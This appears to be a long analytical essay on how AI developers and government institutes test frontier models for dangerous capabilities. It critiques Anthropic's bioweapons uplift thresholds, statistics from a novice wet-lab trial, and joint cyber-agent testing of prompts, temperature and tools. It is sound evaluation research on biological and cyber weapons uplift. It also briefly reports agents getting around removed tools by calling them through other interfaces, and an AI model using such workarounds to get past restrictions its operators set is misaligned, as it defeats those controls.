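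How Anthropic counted attempts also mattered in the virology tasks. It took the best of five attempts for the first task and reported pass@5 for the second. If the 72% on the second task is an average over parts that the model either completed or failed, and the attempts were independent, the model's score with one attempt could be anywhere from about 22% to 72%. The lower figure applies if every part was equally hard for the model, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)^5 is about 0.72. So the model could have scored well below the rule-out line with one attempt. Allowing five attempts makes sense for a rule-out test, but it also makes the 80% rule-in line easier to exceed.

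Some of the other cutoffs are hard to defend. On the bioweapons questions, a model has to outscore the experts on 27 of 33. A model about as good as the experts would outscore them on roughly half, so reaching 27 means being clearly better than people with doctorates in the field, although the capability threshold concerns help for people with an undergraduate degree. The cutoff for the image questions is too easy to reach. Every recent Claude model had beaten the expert average by then, so Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the models of concern from the rest.

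Anthropic also tested for a higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate means. Both models scored below the lower line on four of six computational biology tasks. On some tasks, though, they could get very high scores by finding or remembering published answers, without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. An outside expert thought Opus 4 was about as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that both new models were still far from the higher threshold.

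### The weapons-planning trial

The trial with people came closest to measuring uplift directly. Anthropic hired participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with access to its extended-thinking and research modes. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

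The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted group's average by the control group's to calculate uplift. The uplift for Opus 4 was 2.53, a little under the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its threat analysis.

This verdict depended heavily on the control group's average score. If that average had been about 2.5 percentage points lower, the uplift would have exceeded 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have been enough. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side of each average, so the trial was too imprecise to distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 3.

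The upper line had a worse defect, because a fivefold uplift over the control group's 25% would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic also expressed this line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, no model could have reached it either, since the largest possible gap was 75. If it means a score of 80%, the line was reachable but corresponds to an uplift of 3.2, not 5. AI Lab Watch calls the thresholds in this trial and in the 33-question test absurd, which is a fair description of the fivefold line. Anthropic might not have been able to see the mistake in advance, because the highest possible ratio depends on the control group's score.

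If Anthropic had counted only workable plans, Opus 4 would have looked much less dangerous. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so both groups would have scored zero. A plan that is 63% correct could still be very useful to someone who can find and fix the remaining errors, but the trial did not test whether these participants could.

Anthropic considered such a text-based trial a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and hands-on skills (tacit knowledge). It kept similar thresholds anyway, to be conservative. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic had funded longer studies of laboratory skills, and an independent trial later put novices in an actual laboratory.

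### Stricter safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of its weights and against misuse for weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required these safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition applied to Opus 4 because its uplift of 2.53 was under 2.8 but too close to it, and the virology results and the experts' findings had increased the company's concern.

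This rule requires evidence that a model is safe, so a weak test leads to more safeguards rather than to a missed danger. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist thought its newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons.

Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started preparing the safeguards for models it expected soon, even though its previous model did not need them. A company can much more easily admit that it cannot rule out a danger when the safeguards are ready than when the admission would delay a release. The Opus 4 decision is therefore weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if the safeguards were missing.

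The case of Claude Sonnet 4 shows that the phrase "sufficiently far below" is imprecise. The model scored above the 50% rule-out line on both virology tasks and beat the experts on the image questions, but Anthropic still placed it below the threshold and released it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. The company relied on Deloitte's experts, who found it similar to the previous model, and on the uplift of 1.70. That figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, though Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its decision. The verdict may well be right, but Anthropic never published an uplift figure between 1.70 and 2.53 at which a model stops being far enough below the threshold.

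### Whether company reports support their conclusions

AI Lab Watch found similar gaps in the reports of three companies, who usually do not say which scores would have changed their conclusions. It complained that Anthropic mostly does not explain its thresholds or say which tests decide the verdict. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Opus 4 was itself possibly dangerous, so a less capable model could be dangerous too.

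OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. On their face, these results suggest that o3 already had this capability, and AI Lab Watch found no explanation of why OpenAI thought otherwise. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was less capable than experts, or thought it was safe even if it was more capable.

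The site also doubted that Anthropic's tests had drawn out the models' full abilities. On part of an AI research test called RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older version. The two organisations' methods thus produced a gap in scores for the older version about ten times as large as the gap Anthropic measured between the two versions.

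On this last point, the critique quotes a caveat from Anthropic that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's. That may be true, but it leaves open which scores better reflect what a capable user could get from the model. Anthropic's partial answer to the charge of secrecy is that it withholds some thresholds and results on weapons because they are sensitive, and shares the complete assessment with its external testing partners. Sensitivity is a good reason to keep the details of a pathogen task private, but not to withhold the rule the company uses to get from seven results to one verdict, since that rule would not help anyone build a weapon.

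### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

The policy kept changing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused it of breaking that promise with Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By March 2025, Anthropic had added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, so it did have a higher biological criterion before it released Opus 4. But anyone relying on the 2023 wording had to learn from a later document that it no longer applied.

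Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 2026, changed the form of the verdict. It has chapters on regular Risk Reports and their external review. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documents, the company puts less weight on results that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company gathers evidence from automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and third-party assessments. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the determination after internal feedback. Anthropic still uses the ASL names, but only for sets of safeguards.

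Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and kept the ASL-3 safeguards. The verdict on Mythos 5 had itself been close. Anthropic wrote in that model's June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2.

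In September 2026, Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. For the sister model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company relied on its being less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. The inference is sound if Opus 5.5 is in fact below CB-2 and if the tests on which Sonnet 5.5 did better have little to do with weapons.

Comparisons like these save work, and they are safe as long as the comparison model is stronger and was thoroughly assessed. They become risky when each new model is slightly stronger than the last and the company treats each step as too small to matter. Anthropic warned of this in 2025, when it declined to treat its creative-biology questions as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher threshold. It compared the problem to boiling a frog, because small changes can hide the fact that a model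 has crossed an important line.

The line between CB-1 and CB-2 also depends on what counts as "novel". One expert might call a known virus with one altered property novel, while another might call it a variant. In the Opus 4 trial, an outsider could compare 2.53 with 2.8 and see how close the result was. A judgement that a model does not reach CB-2 comes with no such number, so an outsider has to trust the people who made it or the external reviewers who checked it.

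### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has made similar decisions about cyberattacks. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic had not made a definite finding about Opus 4. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers.

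Google DeepMind sets an alert line below the level it considers critical. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when the company released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it disclosed that the model had passed the alert line for cyberattacks. The critical level was help that cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The company thought a revision within the next few months might reach this level, so it sped up its work on safeguards. The alert line served the same purpose as Anthropic's 2023 buffer, and passing it did not halt the release. Outsiders could not check how close the model was to the critical level because, as AI Lab Watch points out, Google DeepMind did not publish its cyber thresholds.

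### Fixed lines or overall judgement

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can see that 17 is less than 27, or that a fivefold uplift is impossible when the control group scores 25%. Mistakes are much harder to find if the company publishes only an overall judgement.

A fixed threshold is also harder to move under commercial pressure, or at least harder to move unnoticed. Eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders could see it and argue about it because the company had written down the old standard and logged the change. Newman and colleagues want to go further and have governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds, much as independent bodies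 decide how safe food and medicines must be. They also recommend wide safety margins, which would have helped when the uplift was 2.53 and the threshold was 2.8.

The main argument for using judgement is that a company that applied every threshold mechanically would sometimes act on flaws in its tests. On a data-processing task, Anthropic set the threshold at a 20% success rate, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%. Taken literally, this meant Anthropic could not claim that the model was below the first autonomy level. Anthropic instead declared the test saturated and relied on the others. On the 33 bioweapons questions, Opus 4 scored one point lower than the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic attributed to noisy human grading. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether such tests measure an amateur's ability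 to develop a weapon at all.

But saturation does not make a model safe, and a developer that retires a saturated rule-out test without a harder replacement should move its verdict towards "cannot rule out". AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic had called its laboratory-biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier remark.

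A developer could use both approaches by publishing beforehand how the tests combine into a verdict, then letting its experts make that verdict stricter but not more lenient. The Opus 4 decision fits this rule, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though the trial result was on the acceptable side of the line. The Sonnet 4 decision probably does not, because expert opinion helped to clear a model that had exceeded the rule-out line on both virology tasks. The rule would be unworkable if saturated tests stayed in the set, because every new model would exceed their lines. The developer would have to replace them with harder tests before testing the next model, when it did not yet know which tests would favour a release.

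## A laboratory trial with novices and its pre-stated main outcome

Anthropic's planning trial left open whether people could do the laboratory work, and in the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with the leading language models of the time were no more likely to complete a set of core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The researchers had named completion of these tasks as their main outcome before the trial began. Several of their other measures favour the language models, so the verdict depends on which measure is used.

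### The participants, the tasks and the registered plan

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in the use of language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to an internet arm and 77 to an assisted arm.

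Participants in the internet arm could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and research databases, and could read online forums but not post in them. Filters blocked their access to language models. Participants in the assisted arm had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that one of these models, Claude Opus 4, reached the biological threshold. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

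Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks are the core of the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

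Success depended on laboratory measurements, such as the share of cells still alive or an exact match to a DNA sequence. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two arms together, so the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging.

The registered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, with dropouts counted as failures. The researchers planned to test only for a benefit from language models, at the 5% significance level. They later cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. They also replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts. They made both changes before the analysts knew who was in which arm, so nobody could have chosen them to favour one side. The registration,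 analysis plan and code are public, so outsiders can check what changed.

### One dataset, two readings

| Outcome | Assisted arm | Internet arm | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
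| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

Only four people in the assisted arm and five in the internet arm completed the core tasks. If language models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model after the fact. It combines the results of all five tasks and accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that language models multiply the success rate by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32.

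These results are compatible, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant. With nine completions in total, the main comparison is consistent with anything from a quarter of the base rate to 2.6 times that rate, and 1.42 lies well inside this range. The Bayesian model uses far more data, but it mostly estimates how much language models help with a typical task, whereas the main outcome is whether a novice completes all of the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues that the stricter outcome is appropriate because failing any one of the three tasks means failing to build the virus. Getting better at growing cells is of little use to someone who cannot assemble the DNA, and the language models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for that assembly.

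A criterion fixed in advance would settle which reading counts only if it also assigned the burden of proof. If a regulator had ruled that a model reaches the threshold when the trial shows a significant benefit on the registered main outcome, the mid-2025 models would stay below it, whatever the Bayesian estimate. If the regulator had instead required evidence that the models do not double novices' success rate, the trial would not have cleared them, because its interval extends to 2.62. Hong and colleagues registered a scientific hypothesis, not a rule for releasing models. Under their plan, the first reading is the finding, but what a developer should do about it remains open.

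### How large an effect the trial could miss

A trial's power is its chance of giving a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the assisted arm would complete the core tasks. The internet arm's actual completion rate was about a third of the assumed rate, which left far fewer successes to compare than planned.

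The following calculation is not in the paper. In a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). With about 76 people in each arm and a base rate of 6.6%, the success rate p in the assisted arm must satisfy

p − 0.066 = 2.8 · √[(0.066 · 0.934 + p(1 − p)) / 76],

which gives p ≈ 0.22. This is more than three times the base rate, or about 17 of the 77 people in the assisted arm. The trial's own test was one-sided, which lowers the requirement, but Fisher's test is strict with small counts, which raises it again. An exact calculation for that test gives a little over 21%.

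The paper's own power analysis gives higher power than the exact calculation. For an odds ratio of 2, or a success rate of about 12% in the assisted arm, the paper gives 36% power and the exact calculation gives 24%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a success rate of about 17%, the figures are 73% and 59%. The paper may have used a less strict test. Extending its figures suggests 80% power at a success rate of about 19%.

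Either way, a trial of this size would probably miss a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The chance of missing it is about 71% by the exact calculation. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take roughly 320 people in each arm, about four times as many as Active Site had.

A developer therefore cannot treat a non-significant result in such a trial as ruling out a dangerous capability. The confidence interval is a better guide, and here it excludes a threefold increase but not a doubling. The interval excludes somewhat more than the power calculation suggested because the assisted arm happened to do slightly worse than the internet arm.

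In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers decide before an uplift study begins what the smallest effect that matters for safety is, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, they would run an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude effects that large. Their example is a fivefold uplift, which at a base rate of 6.6% would mean 33% of the assisted arm succeeding. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect and exclude an effect of that size.

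The verdict then depends on whether five is the right number. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, offers some evidence of what a fivefold increase would mean. They asked 77 forecasters and experts about the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold difference, with 25% success with language models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Someone who considers a doubling of that risk unacceptable should set the line below five. A fixed ratio also fails when the success rate without a model is high, which is why Anthropic's fivefold line was impossible to reach.

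*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. In Active Site's trial, with a two-sided test, this would have raised the success rate needed for 80% power from about 22% to about 28%. Vaccaro and colleagues instead prefer the looser 5% level and lenient corrections for testing several outcomes, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The strict level makes sense for a researcher who wants to claim that language models help novices, but for a developer who wants to claim that they don't, it mainly makes a reassuring result easier to obtain.

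### What would move the result

If one more person in the assisted arm had succeeded and one fewer in the internet arm, the assisted arm would have had the higher success rate, 6.5% against 5.3%, but the difference would still have been far from significant. With five successes in the internet arm, the assisted arm would have needed 13 for a significant difference.

A different end point could have produced a significant result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the assisted arm succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet arm (P = 0.025). This result alone does not prove uplift, because the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and language models had no effect on any task, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%, and analysing a second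 group of participants raises that chance further. The advantage in growing cells may well be real, since the assisted arm also succeeded about six days earlier, but it covers only one task out of three.

Partial credit also favours the assisted arm. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the assisted arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These are not 21 independent results, though, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets more people started tends to stay ahead for several steps. The registered intermediate goals provide weaker support, with the assisted arm ahead on three of four and no statistically significant differences. Partial progress still matters for the threat, because a real attacker who is halfway there after eight weeks can keep going.

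Better prompting might have helped. Some participants in the assisted arm hardly used the language models, and 40% never uploaded an image, though photographs of sick-looking cells were an obvious thing to ask about. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the language models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. I put little weight on this finding because the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

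The kind of task also matters. In a study Scale Labs ran with SecureBio and university researchers, novices using language models outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks of biosecurity tasks. Those tasks were done entirely on a computer, so a novice could succeed by giving a correct answer, without having to keep cells alive.

Newer models are the most obvious reason to expect a different result today. Before the trial ended, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with language models. After learning the real figures, respondents expected the success rate with language models to reach only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their first forecasts were too high, and the new ones may also be wrong, perhaps by being too low. If the new forecasts are right, a repeat of the same size would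 almost certainly find no significant difference in 2026, and probably none in 2030.

### A later trial on planning

Amazon has since run an uplift trial with criteria it set beforehand. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) specified who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and how to measure a material improvement over public tools. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

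One group planned with a model from the start, another planned without one, and a third planned without one on the first day and revised its plan with one on the second. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. But no group revised its plan without a model, so part of any improvement on the second day could come from the extra time.

Some assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A criterion based only on the quality of the instructions could have given a more alarming verdict than one based on comparing the groups. The trial covers more kinds of weapon than Active Site's, but it assesses only written plans.

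### Realism, cost and delay

Active Site's trial was more realistic than a planning exercise, but it left out much of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous procedure. These omissions made the work easier than a real attack, which makes the low success rates stronger evidence of safety. Other rules made the work harder, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks.

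The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors. He compares this with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company with a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it cannot wait for such a trial.

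He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies apply to each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical version of this, which would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores translate into uplift and then predict a new model's uplift. This would first require many comparable trials, and their review lists nine public evaluations, four of which don't state a sample size. Active Site's result also shows how far benchmark scores and laboratory performance can diverge.

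*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and questions whether such studies should aim for statistical power at all. It recommends describing in detail how people work with a model, arguing that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. Such descriptions can explain a result, as the faulty DNA sequences do in Active Site's trial. But a company deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards must answer yes or no, and without an agreed number it can interpret a detailed description as support for either answer.

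Testing only twice a year also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds a large uplift three months after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards, although it will have accepted a higher risk until then. A developer that publishes the weights can't tighten the safeguards afterwards, so it would need the trial result before release.

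## The international joint test of AI agents and the effect of prompts, settings and judges

Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so most verdicts depend on automated tests. Someone has to choose the prompt, settings and grader for each test. A network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union has run three joint exercises to learn how much these choices matter.

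In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics questions, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the gap came from how each institute's program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be. After the institutes fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. On a reading-comprehension test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

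The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The European Commission announced the results in July in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes wanted to learn about methods, so they anonymised the models and treated the scores as secondary. One strand covered cyberattacks, and the other fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

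### Two changes to the prompt

The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two openly released models, Model E and Model F. They used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag exercises from Cybench and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode, both public test sets. Each model made ten attempts at every exercise, with a command line, a tool for running Python programs and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

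The testers tried several new prompts on Model E and chose two for the full comparison. One told the model to write out a chain of reasoning. The other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. Evaluators usually add such instructions to raise scores, but here average scores fell.

| Intercode success rate | Original prompt | Chain of reasoning | Steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
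| Model E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

On Cybench, where both models did badly, the changes were small. Model E's score fell from 10.5% to 9.0% and 10.0%, and Model F's fell from 8.2% to 7.7% with the worked example.

A drop of 5.5 points on Intercode is only about four exercises out of 79, but it could change the verdict. If the threshold were 65%, Model E would reach it with the original prompt and stay below it with either of the other two.

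Chance variation between attempts probably does not explain Model E's drop on these exercises. With the chain-of-reasoning prompt, its score on one round of all 79 exercises had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the average over ten rounds has a standard error of 4.5/√10, or about 1.4 points. If scores with the original prompt varied as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the observed drop is 2.7 times as large. A drop this large is more likely to occur by chance among the table's four such comparisons than in a single one, but it still looks real. However, Seah and colleagues found no significant effect of the prompt when they analysed all the cyber data together.

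### How HiBayES separates the effects

For that analysis they used HiBayES, a statistical method that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed for tests with few attempts and with tasks that come in groups. It starts from counts, such as seven successes in ten attempts by Model E at one exercise with one prompt. Behind each count it assumes a probability of success p, whose log-odds are a sum of separate effects:

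log(p / (1 − p)) = exercise + model + prompt + tools + tokens + temperature + (temperature × model).

The exercise term represents how easy an exercise is, and the last term allows temperature, a setting explained below, to affect the two models differently. Every prompt is tested on the same exercises, so a hard exercise lowers the score with every prompt, and this effect is counted in the exercise term. The prompt term includes only changes in score that go with the prompt across exercises and models.

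The method also treats the exercises in one benchmark as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme results part of the way towards the benchmark's average. An agent often solves an exercise every time or never, so ten identical outcomes on one exercise are much weaker evidence than ten on different exercises. To allow for this, the method lets the success rate on each exercise differ somewhat from what the sum predicts. It then calculates a 95% credible interval for every term, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. An effect is not significant if its interval includes zero.

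Model E's drop is compatible with the non-significant result because the drop concerns one model on 79 particular exercises, while the HiBayES analysis estimates a single effect for each prompt across both models and both benchmarks. The only interaction the analysis includes is between temperature and model. Model F lost less than a point on Intercode with the chain-of-reasoning prompt, and neither model changed much on Cybench, which makes the shared effect small and uncertain. The analysis also has to allow for the possibility that a prompt suits some exercises and not others.

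The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the prompt. With the original prompt, Model E's odds of success on Intercode were about 2.1 to 1. The chain-of-reasoning prompt lowered them to 1.6 to 1, while moving to Cybench lowered them to 0.12 to 1. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of exercises. Model E scores 48% across the two benchmarks if every exercise counts equally, but 39% if each benchmark does. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Its overall score is 78% if every question counts equally, but about 65% if the two fields have equal weight.

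A non-significant effect can still be large enough to matter. Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals remain wide even with ten attempts per exercise. Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two results as different if their intervals do not overlap, inconclusive if they overlap partly, and equivalent if one lies wholly inside the other. The last part of this rule is risky because a very small test produces a very wide interval, which will often contain the interval from a better test, so poor data can look like evidence of equivalence. The equivalence test that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend for uplift studies avoids this problem.

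*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. On the rough figures above, the intervals for Model E's two scores just overlap, although the difference is 2.7 standard errors. The strict rule makes sense for someone ranking models who wants to avoid announcing a winner too early. But an evaluator who uses it to check whether a verdict is robust will miss some of the prompts that change the verdict.

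There is still a good case for using some hierarchical method. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper that promotes the HiBayES software, compares four methods and finds that methods that ignore how tasks are grouped can make models appear to differ when they don't.

### Temperature, tools and token limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. It was the only setting with a significant effect in the HiBayES analysis, and only for Model E. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many distinct actions, but its score fell by 39%. Model F changed little, possibly because its other settings blocked unlikely tokens at any temperature. The list of key findings at the end of the cyber strand swaps the two models, attributing the decline to Model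 F. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error in its summary.

Removing a tool also had no significant effect, because the models usually found a way around the loss. The testers took away either the Python tool or the command-line tools, but both programs stayed installed and the prompt still listed the missing tool. The models started Python from the command line when the Python tool was missing, and ran command-line commands from inside Python when the command-line tools were missing. These workarounds used many more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by about 13 and Model F's by about 120. The same change might have lowered the scores a lot under a tighter token budget, but an experiment that varies one setting at a time cannot detect such a combined effect.

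Doubling the budget of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used the whole original budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. This may be because Model E got stuck, since the logs of 55% of its attempts contain a point where it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, partly because it often gave up, as it did in about 40% of its failed attempts under the original prompt. If an agent gives up with most of its budget unused, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill, and a scaffold that makes it continue might get a different result.

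Seah and colleagues also estimated the effect of smaller token budgets without rerunning the tests. They counted only the successes that had used fewer tokens than each hypothetical limit. For both models, the gains from a larger budget levelled off before 1 million tokens. They caution that a more capable model or another benchmark might need more.

### Partial reliability and broken test environments

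How attempts were counted affected the score much more than any prompt did. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode exercises in some attempts but not others, and Model F solved 45 that way. All of these exercises count as solved under a rule that accepts one success in ten attempts, like Anthropic's 2023 rule, but none do under a rule that requires success every time. Switching between these rules therefore changes the score by 49 percentage points for Model E and 57 for Model F, roughly ten times the largest drop from a prompt.

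The average scores settled after about five attempts, and five more did little to reduce the uncertainty. Stopping at five therefore suits a test that reports an average, but if the criterion is whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, it would miss some of the exercises the model can solve.

Problems with the test setup caused some failures. In one Intercode exercise, the agent had to download a file, but the test machine could not find the site, and all 20 attempts by the two models failed. The file opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another exercise called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

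To find more cases, the institutes searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable". They found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models worked on the same exercises, so the gap suggests the faults depended partly on what an agent tried. A keyword search may also count errors the agent itself caused, such as a timeout in its own slow program.

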